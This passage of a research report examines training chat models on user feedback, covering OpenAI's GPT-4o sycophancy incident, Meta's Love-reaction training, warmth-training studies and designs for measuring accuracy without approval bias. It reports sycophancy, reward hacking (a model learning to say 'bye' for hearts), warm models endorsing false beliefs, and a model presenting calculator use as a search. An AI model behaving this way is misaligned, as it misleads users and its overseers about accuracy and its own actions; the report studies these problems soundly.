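OpenAI was more tentative about how the changes caused the sycophancy. Its 2 May account said that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In the formula, weakening the other rewards has the same effect as raising $\lambda$. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

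OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes the ratings as one of the signals OpenAI generally uses to teach its models. The later account describes the reward based on them as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward and that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

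He may be right about thumbs up, but OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping thumbs down, which it says usually means something went wrong. The experiment with medical answers also suggested that readers' disapproval is more informative than their approval. A developer could, for instance, treat a thumbs down as a reason to check the answer and give a thumbs up very little weight.

#### What OpenAI promised to change

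In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some releases early.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That change could help with advice that people approve of at first but later regret.

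OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits would be a convenient measure but a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a model that took their side. Any measure of satisfaction would also miss factual errors that users never discover.

### Training for "Love" reactions

Meta has published a much more detailed test of the training loop. In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply to choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to train a chat model. They call the hearts implicit signals, but hearts are explicit feedback as this report uses the term, because users choose to give them.

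Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in that period, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The researchers adjusted for first-day usage, but these are still correlations. Someone looking for company may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the replies.

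Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had a Love reaction, to predict when users would give one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
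|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | none | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The two increases in Love reactions are 9.7% and 28% in relative terms. In their introduction, Han and colleagues claim an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with 28% more Love reactions also had the 16% drop in helpfulness. The 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and give several Love reactions.

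Helpfulness here is the prediction of another reward model, which Meta trained on the preferences of paid annotators, so the 16% drop does not measure lost accuracy. A more direct reason to worry about accuracy is that the Love reward model seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so its $a$ in the formula was apparently small. The model also tended to penalise refusals, even appropriate ones, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

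The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest increases in hearts came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Average answer length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

#### Why the model said goodbye

Meta's users often gave a heart when a conversation was ending well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this link, and the chat model learned to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version that gave hearts the most weight answered each message with another farewell.

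The users presumably gave hearts because they had enjoyed the conversation, and "bye" only signaled that it was over. Because the two were correlated, training taught the model to say "bye" more often. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

The farewells themselves account for little of the 28% gain. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If those replies were still twice as likely to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

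#### Using the same signal to judge the result

Han and colleagues also used the reward model to predict the results of A/B tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, but only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those checks, Meta would use predicted Love reactions to train the model and screen releases, then actual Love reactions to confirm the result.

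### Training for warmth

Meta's experiment shows that training on approval can make a model warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth itself reduces accuracy, without using any ratings. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, making them warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, to write like the new replies.

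The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and kinds of prompt.

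When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. People who confide in a warm model may therefore get less accurate answers than people who just ask their question, even though those who confide are more engaged.

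Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten conversations doesn't by itself explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

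Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a test of school mathematics. The GPT-4o update also did well on offline tests.

Nobody has tested whether training on hearts makes a model warmer and, as a result, less accurate. The two experiments make each step plausible, but they trained models differently. Ibrahim and colleagues trained only on style, while Meta also rewarded helpfulness, which may have prevented some of the errors.

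The harm may also depend on how developers make a model warm. The researchers note that friendly human writing often softens the truth, and suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on one standard test. As an alternative, Cheung and Yang use training data that pairs disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies.

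### Learning from what users write next

Few users rate answers, but many complain about them or ask for changes. This implicit feedback can also show developers what was wrong with an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether such feedback improves a model, using data from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

They compared several ways of training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One used only user approval, training the model towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. In one of these, GPT-4o-mini first saw the user's criticism of the old answer. The table gives the WildChat results on two sets of test questions, scored by GPT-4, with higher scores being better.

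| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Approval or disapproval only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

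Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that Mistral gained nothing on MT-Bench. Approval alone helped Mistral but slightly lowered Vicuna's WildBench score. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which required no feedback.

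Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows WildBench requests less closely because those requests are already explicit. A complaint often contains a new request as well as a correction. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" If the user hadn't originally asked for labels, the first answer may have been good, and training the model to add them would suit this user better than other users.

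Another of their tests supports this. On LMSYS, a reward model compared the answers GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the complaint. It preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when its input included only the original request.

A language model graded both sets of questions, so none of these scores measures accuracy. The feedback labels were also poor. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified user messages as positive, negative or no feedback only 55% of the time.

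### The case for using user logs

Implicit feedback may still be valuable if developers filter it well. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents UNO, a system for doing this. UNO discards conversations in which the user never replied, then has a language model turn the remaining feedback into rules. If a user complains that a news article about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and explain why the research matters. UNO also discards conversations that yield no rules. For the rest, the model rewrites the original answer to follow the rules.

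UNO then groups similar requests and estimates how surprising the feedback is. The model predicts which rules would apply to a request without seeing the user's reaction, and UNO compares these predictions with the real rules. If the two are close, UNO trains a small add-on to the model for that group of requests. If they are far apart, or if the add-on doesn't win enough comparisons against the original model, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic comments on a draft answer, and the unchanged model revises the draft.

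This caution makes sense because surprising feedback could be a user's mistake or information the model lacks. Wang and colleagues argue that the model can't distinguish the two, and call this the signal-or-noise dilemma. It is especially hard to resolve when the model is confidently wrong, because correct complaints then look surprising. UNO at least keeps such complaints to train the critic.

In the main test, UNO raised the scores of two models, Qwen3-8B and phi-4, on all four groups of tasks. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 6.1 points on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 100, and four of the eight were statistically significant. Filtering the conversations was not enough to produce these gains. When the researchers applied two standard training methods to the same filtered data, each method led to lower scores than the original model's in five of the eight comparisons. In the worst case,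 phi-4's score fell from 46.5 to 32.6.

The main test graded answers with each dataset's own measure, so the gains don't simply reflect users' approval. But a language model played the users, and real people may give less consistent feedback. UNO again did better than the alternatives after training on real WildChat conversations, but those answers were graded by WildReward-8B, a reward model that other researchers had trained on people's reactions to chatbots. This result shows that UNO learned to write answers that the reward model predicts users will like, but not whether those answers were more accurate.

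### Tracing a behaviour back to its cause

Researchers sometimes look at the answers that users approved of, find a common behaviour such as reassurance, and conclude that the model learned it by being trained on approval. This doesn't follow, because

$$\frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{approved})}$$

If users approve of reassuring answers twice as often as they approve of answers overall, reassurance will be twice as common among approved answers as among all answers. This is true of any model, including one whose developer has never collected a rating.

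Farewells in the replies of Meta's chat model are an example. In the data Meta used to train the reward model, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. If 0.72% of the replies in that data contained "bye", the same share as in replies from the version trained without hearts, then about 1.4% of the replies with a heart did. "Bye" was over-represented before Meta trained on hearts, because of when people give them.

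Other kinds of training can produce behaviour that users happen to like. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment agreed with wrong beliefs more often, even though no users had rated their answers. A developer may also choose a friendly personality. OpenAI's April 2025 update was partly meant to improve GPT-4o's default personality. Patterns in users' ratings may also not carry over into training. Anthropic, for example, found that its preference model neither favoured nor avoided disempowering answers.

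The prompts may also affect how comforting the approved replies are. Almost any chat model will give a more comforting reply to someone who writes "I feel awful, am I a bad friend?" than to someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula. If people also rate replies more generously in personal conversations, comforting replies will be common among the approved ones.

Users can also use praise as part of a prompt. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, with users praising the model to encourage it to go further. A researcher who counted this praise as approval would find harmful compliance among the most approved behaviours.

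Meta trained three versions of its model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose with that weight, so Meta could show that the training caused the increase. Someone studying a log from a single released model can't make this comparison. OpenAI had complete records of how it trained GPT-4o, but it had made several changes at once, so it could only say that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

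## Study designs that separate the user's effect from the scoring

To find out how much users' habits improve the answers they get, a company would have to collect data for that purpose. Ordinary logs leave out what users who gave no feedback thought, what the same user would have got with a different prompt, and whether the answer was right. Four study designs can each supply part of this missing information.

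### Asking randomly chosen users for ratings

Thumbs ratings come from people who decide to give them. A company can instead pick users at random, ask each of them about a recent answer, and keep a record of everyone it asked. Some people still won't reply, but the company can now estimate who is likely to. *Inverse-probability weighting* then counts each reply in proportion to how rare replies from such users are:

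$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i Y_i}{\hat p_i}$$

$N$ is the number of people asked, $R_i$ is 1 if person $i$ replied and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is 1 if they were satisfied, and $\hat p_i$ is the estimated probability that someone like them replies.

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 newcomers and 1,000 long-standing users. 100 newcomers reply, of whom 60 are satisfied, and 400 long-standing users reply, of whom 320 are satisfied. The unweighted satisfaction rate is 76% (380 of 500), which mostly reflects the long-standing users. Weighting counts each newcomer's reply ten times and each long-standing user's 2.5 times, which gives 1,400 satisfied users out of 2,000, or 70%.

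TikTok uses this method for surveys about its videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, use a model to predict the probability that a user will answer a survey they have been shown, then weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. One of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before.

The weights correct only for differences that the company has recorded. If pleased users reply more often than displeased users with the same tenure, country and survey history, both groups get the same weight and the bias remains. In the earlier example of thumbs ratings, where 4% of pleased users and 1% of displeased users responded, every response would get a weight of 40 and the estimated share of pleased users would still be 80% instead of 50%.

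A high response rate limits how much nonresponse can bias a satisfaction estimate. If 60% of the people asked reply and 80% of them are satisfied, then between 48% and 88% of everyone asked are satisfied, whatever the rest think. If only 5% reply and 80% of them are satisfied, the range is 4% to 99%. Paying a random sample of nonrespondents to answer would narrow the range.

The estimate also becomes unstable when replies are rare, because a respondent with a 1% chance of replying counts as 100 people. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions clipping, which caps these weights, as a common remedy, but the cap brings back some of the original bias. The survey also measures only satisfaction, however well it is run.

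### Replaying prompts

A *replay test* measures accuracy directly. Researchers take prompts that new users wrote, rewrite them in the style of experienced users, send both versions to the same model, and grade the replies against checked answers. Like the experiments on tone, this keeps the task, model and settings fixed, and the score doesn't depend on the user's approval.

Suppose the log shows a gap of 5 points between experienced and new users, but replies to the rewritten prompts are only 1 point more accurate than replies to the originals. If the replayed tasks are typical of the log, wording accounts for about 1 point. The other 4 points come from the choice of tasks, follow-up messages, settings or scoring. To measure part of the scoring effect, the researchers can have the LLM judge that produced the logged scores grade the replayed replies. If the gap is 3 points with the judge's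 scores and 1 point with the answer key, the judge's preference for the experienced style adds 2 points.

#### Wording and information

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, ran a replay of this kind on programming prompts. Eighty students who had taken one programming course wrote the prompts, each describing a function for a model to write. In 953 of the prompts, the researchers replaced technical terms with other terms that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". Two Llama 3.1 models then wrote 200 programs for each prompt, and automatic tests checked them.

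Most changes had little or no effect. Some loose terms, such as "print" where the function should return a value, lowered the success rate. But replacing students' loose terms with the standard ones produced no reliable gain, so poor vocabulary was not why the weak prompts failed.

Missing information seemed to matter much more. The researchers listed the details each problem required, such as rounding the total to two decimal places. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it included all of them and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. This part of the study wasn't an experiment, and the comparison is somewhat circular because the researchers based the lists partly on what successful prompts contained.

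A replay test has to specify what the rewriter may change. If the rewriter adds "round to two decimal places", the test is no longer about style, and the new user may not have known that rounding was necessary. Testing two rewrites would be better, one that changes only the wording and one that also adds facts the user knew but left out. Someone would have to ask the user for those facts.

#### What a replay has to keep the same

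Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on real chats in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*. They took WildChat conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied, had a language model rewrite the prompt that came before the complaint, and generated a new reply. When GPT-4o wrote both the new prompt and the new reply, a GPT-4o judge preferred the new reply to the logged one in 79.6% of cases.

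The 79.6% win rate can't be credited to the rewriting alone, because the new replies also came from a different model run, and often presumably from a better model. When Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new reply won only 36.5% of the time. When GPT-4o answered the same Llama rewrites, the new reply won 58.9% of the time. The researchers had also chosen original replies that users disliked, so sending the original prompts again would probably have produced many improvements too. A proper replay has to generate new answers to both the original and the rewritten prompts.

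In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to different image-generation models and asked them to reproduce a target picture. People using DALL-E 3 got closer than people using the older DALL-E 2. To separate the users' effect from the model's, the researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both models at the same time. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage remained when it received the prompts written for DALL-E 2, and the other half came from how its users had adapted their prompts.

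In a third group of the same experiment, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them, which removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning. Researchers who rewrite chat prompts before replaying them should therefore check that each new version keeps the original meaning.

Replays also need to include the earlier conversation. For *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) sent the last message of 180 conversations to GPT-5.4 mini with and without the preceding turns. According to a GPT-5.5 judge, an estimated 44.7% of the answers differed enough to change what the user might do. Some of these differences may be random, because the model answered only once in each condition and its answers to the same conversation can vary. But the answers given with the full conversation scored 0.49 points higher on a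 scale from 0 to 4, which is hard to explain by chance.

#### Privacy and live conditions

OpenAI has shown that replays are possible on a very large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The study measured misbehaviour, but a company could measure accuracy by using the same system with an answer key.

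To protect privacy, the researchers removed identifying information and used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They also left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions would weaken a study of experienced users, who may be better at attaching the right file. Outside researchers can use public chats such as WildChat, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions from WildChat were less accurate.

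Williams and colleagues made their largest error when they used a replay to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay system and the live product.

Replaying single replies cannot measure the benefit of follow-up messages, because if a rewritten prompt produces a different answer, the user's next message in the log still responds to the original one.

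### Checking a random sample

A company may already have an LLM judge's score for every conversation. Experts can't check a million conversations, but they can check a few thousand chosen at random and measure how wrong the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining the two. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

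The first term is the average of the judge's score $f$ over the $N$ unchecked conversations. The second is the average difference between the verified result $Y$ and the judge's score over the $n$ checked conversations. The judge can be biased, even in favour of one group, as long as the experts check a random sample from each group.

In an invented example, the judge passes 73% of long-standing users' conversations and 67% of newer users'. Experts then check a sample from each group.

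| | Long-standing users | Newer users |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, unchecked conversations | 73% | 67% |
| Judge, checked sample | 72% | 66% |
| Experts, checked sample | 60% | 58% |
| Corrected success rate | 61% | 59% |

The gap shrinks from 6 points to 2, because the judge was too generous to both groups but more so to the long-standing users.

Estimating the gap precisely requires experts to check many conversations. If the judge and the experts disagree about 15% of conversations, checking 500 per group gives the corrected gap a margin of error of about 4.6 points, more than twice the gap itself. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,700 checked conversations per group. At 20 minutes each, that is roughly 1,800 hours of expert work across both groups. Without the judge, the experts would need to check about 4,600 per group for the same margin. If they disagreed with the judge about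 25% of conversations, using the judge would barely reduce that number.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they predict the verified results badly.

The correction removes the judge's bias from the gap, but not selection bias. Privacy is also harder to protect than in a replay, because experts have to read real conversations and may have to ask users what happened afterwards. If only some users consent, the sample is no longer random.

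#### Ratings of a software agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, first released in October 2025, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to OpenHands, a deployed open-source agent that writes and runs code. Whenever OpenHands finished a piece of work, it prompted the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. The study covers more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, but users rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5%.

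The researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages, whether the agent had ignored an instruction, and whether the code was pushed to a shared repository. They then combined the real and predicted ratings with a version of the formula above that gives the predictions an adjustable weight.

Each new conversation used a randomly assigned version of the agent, so users couldn't choose the model. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5 to 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 about 7 to 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's text and appendix give slightly different figures. Based on real ratings alone, the difference between the two Claude models could have been anywhere from −4% to 12%. Adding the predictions narrowed this range to between 2% and 8%.

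Across all its comparisons, the study reports confidence intervals about 40% narrower than with real ratings alone, which is a surprisingly large reduction. Predictions that have a correlation $\rho$ with the real ratings can normally shrink the interval to no less than $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its width. The study's best correlation was 0.29, which would narrow the interval by only about 4%. A 40% reduction would take a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had learned from some of the same ratings that the researchers used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a method for cases where the same scarce data must be used both to train the model and to correct it.

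The ratings weren't a random sample either, because users chose whether to give one. Those who did had sent noticeably more messages. Chen and colleagues found only small differences in the other 14 features, which is reassuring, but they couldn't compare how satisfied the two groups were. Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's errors for people who rate, but it can't be used to determine whether users who didn't rate would have rated the same sessions differently.

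#### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

The researchers also compared the ratings with seven benchmarks for similar kinds of work. The table shows GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, with a minus sign where Claude did better.

| Task | Benchmark | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automated checks | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Testing code | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | 1.8% | 7.5% |
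| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | 15.8% | −6.1% |
| Online research | 14.6% | −7.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | 19.0% | −17.9% |

GPT-5 won on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude for four of the seven kinds of task. The abstract calls this an "anti-correlation", and the paper reports the correlation as both −0.18 and −0.11, but the figures in the table give about +0.3. With only seven tasks, and as few as 35 ratings for some of them, none of these values is strong evidence of a relationship in either direction.

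The disagreement on writing code from scratch is more striking. Users may have cared about things that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as whether the agent understood a vague request. They may also have disliked GPT-5's manner while getting better code from it. Users pushed code in 45% of the rated GPT-5 sessions, compared with 61% for Claude. This suggests that they weren't reacting only to GPT-5's manner, although pushing code doesn't prove that it was right.

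Chen and colleagues' method corrects an estimate of satisfaction, not accuracy, because the $Y$ in their formula is a star rating. In the Amazon study, satisfaction ratings were unrelated to whether the task had succeeded, and even a perfect correction would not make such ratings a measure of success. To estimate accuracy, the company would need to have the code tested in a random sample of sessions.

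### Encouraging some users at random

An *encouragement design* tests what would happen if ordinary users changed their habits, which none of the previous designs shows. A company can't force people to write better prompts, but it can show a randomly chosen half of them a suggestion, such as "Add any background the answer should take into account." The analyst compares verified outcomes for everyone who saw the suggestion, including people who ignored it, with those for everyone who didn't. Comparing only those who followed it would bring back selection bias, because careful users are more likely to follow advice.

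Let $Z$ be 1 for users who saw the suggestion and $D$ be 1 for those who gave more context. The effect of giving context, among users whom the suggestion persuaded, is

$$\frac{E[Y|Z=1]-E[Y|Z=0]}{E[D|Z=1]-E[D|Z=0]}$$

Suppose the suggestion raises the share of users who give context from 30% to 50%, and verified success rises from 60% to 63%. The suggestion raised success by 3 points on average. If all of that gain came from the extra 20% of users who gave context, their success rate rose by 15 points.

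This calculation assumes that the suggestion discourages nobody from adding context and works only through the added context. The suggestion might also prompt people to read the answer more carefully and fix mistakes themselves, in which case 15 points overestimates the effect of context. The simple 3-point comparison doesn't depend on these assumptions, but reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,100 verified outcomes in each group.

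No published study appears to have randomly encouraged users of a deployed chat product to iterate or give more context and then verified the outcomes. Companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published experiments measured other things. For example, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested interfaces that got people to write longer prompts, but looked at whether they felt the resulting text was their own.

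*Vibe Interventions* (2026) shows why random assignment matters. Participants used an AI-generated app meant to help them change their behaviour, and the researchers randomly decided who could ask for revisions. Being able to revise had no detectable effect on any of 11 outcomes. Yet among the 120 people who could revise, those who asked for more revisions were less satisfied and less likely to expect to keep using the app. This is probably because people who disliked the app asked for more changes, but a researcher with data from only those 120 people might conclude that revising made things worse. The outcomes were participants' own ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether revising made the app work better.

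Dropout can also bias an encouragement study. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), two workplace trials each lost about a quarter of their participants. If the suggestion drives impatient users away, survivorship bias could make the encouraged group look better. The company would need to find out what happened to everyone it assigned, including those who dropped out.

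The design can test the effect of users' habits, but not the effect of how long they have been using the model. It could still help explain the gap between long-standing and newer users. If newcomers who adopt the habits of long-standing users catch up, those habits are a plausible cause of the gap.

### Tasks with no checked answer

Three of the four designs need a verified result, which a cover letter or advice about a quarrel doesn't have. Findings from mathematics and code alone may not apply to the writing and advice that make up much of ordinary use.

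Researchers can sometimes design a task so that they know the right answers in advance. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students revising a proposal received eight AI suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The researchers randomly chose which students had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion. Because the researchers already knew which suggestions students should reject, nobody had to judge whether the finished proposal was correct.

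Experts can also compare results without knowing which group they came from. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) did this in a university course, where teaching assistants randomly received AI drafts of feedback on students' work and were free to ignore them. Three course experts who had not taken part in the experiment then judged some of the final feedback in random order. This keeps the user's approval out of the score, but the experts' preferences can still affect it.

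Grading rules can favour one group even when the graders don't know who wrote what. In one of the public-sector trials, some questions could reasonably be answered with "yes" or "no", but such answers scored at most 1 out of 4, while more detailed ones scored higher. People using AI gave one-word answers less than 5% of the time, so some of their advantage on these questions may have come from writing more.
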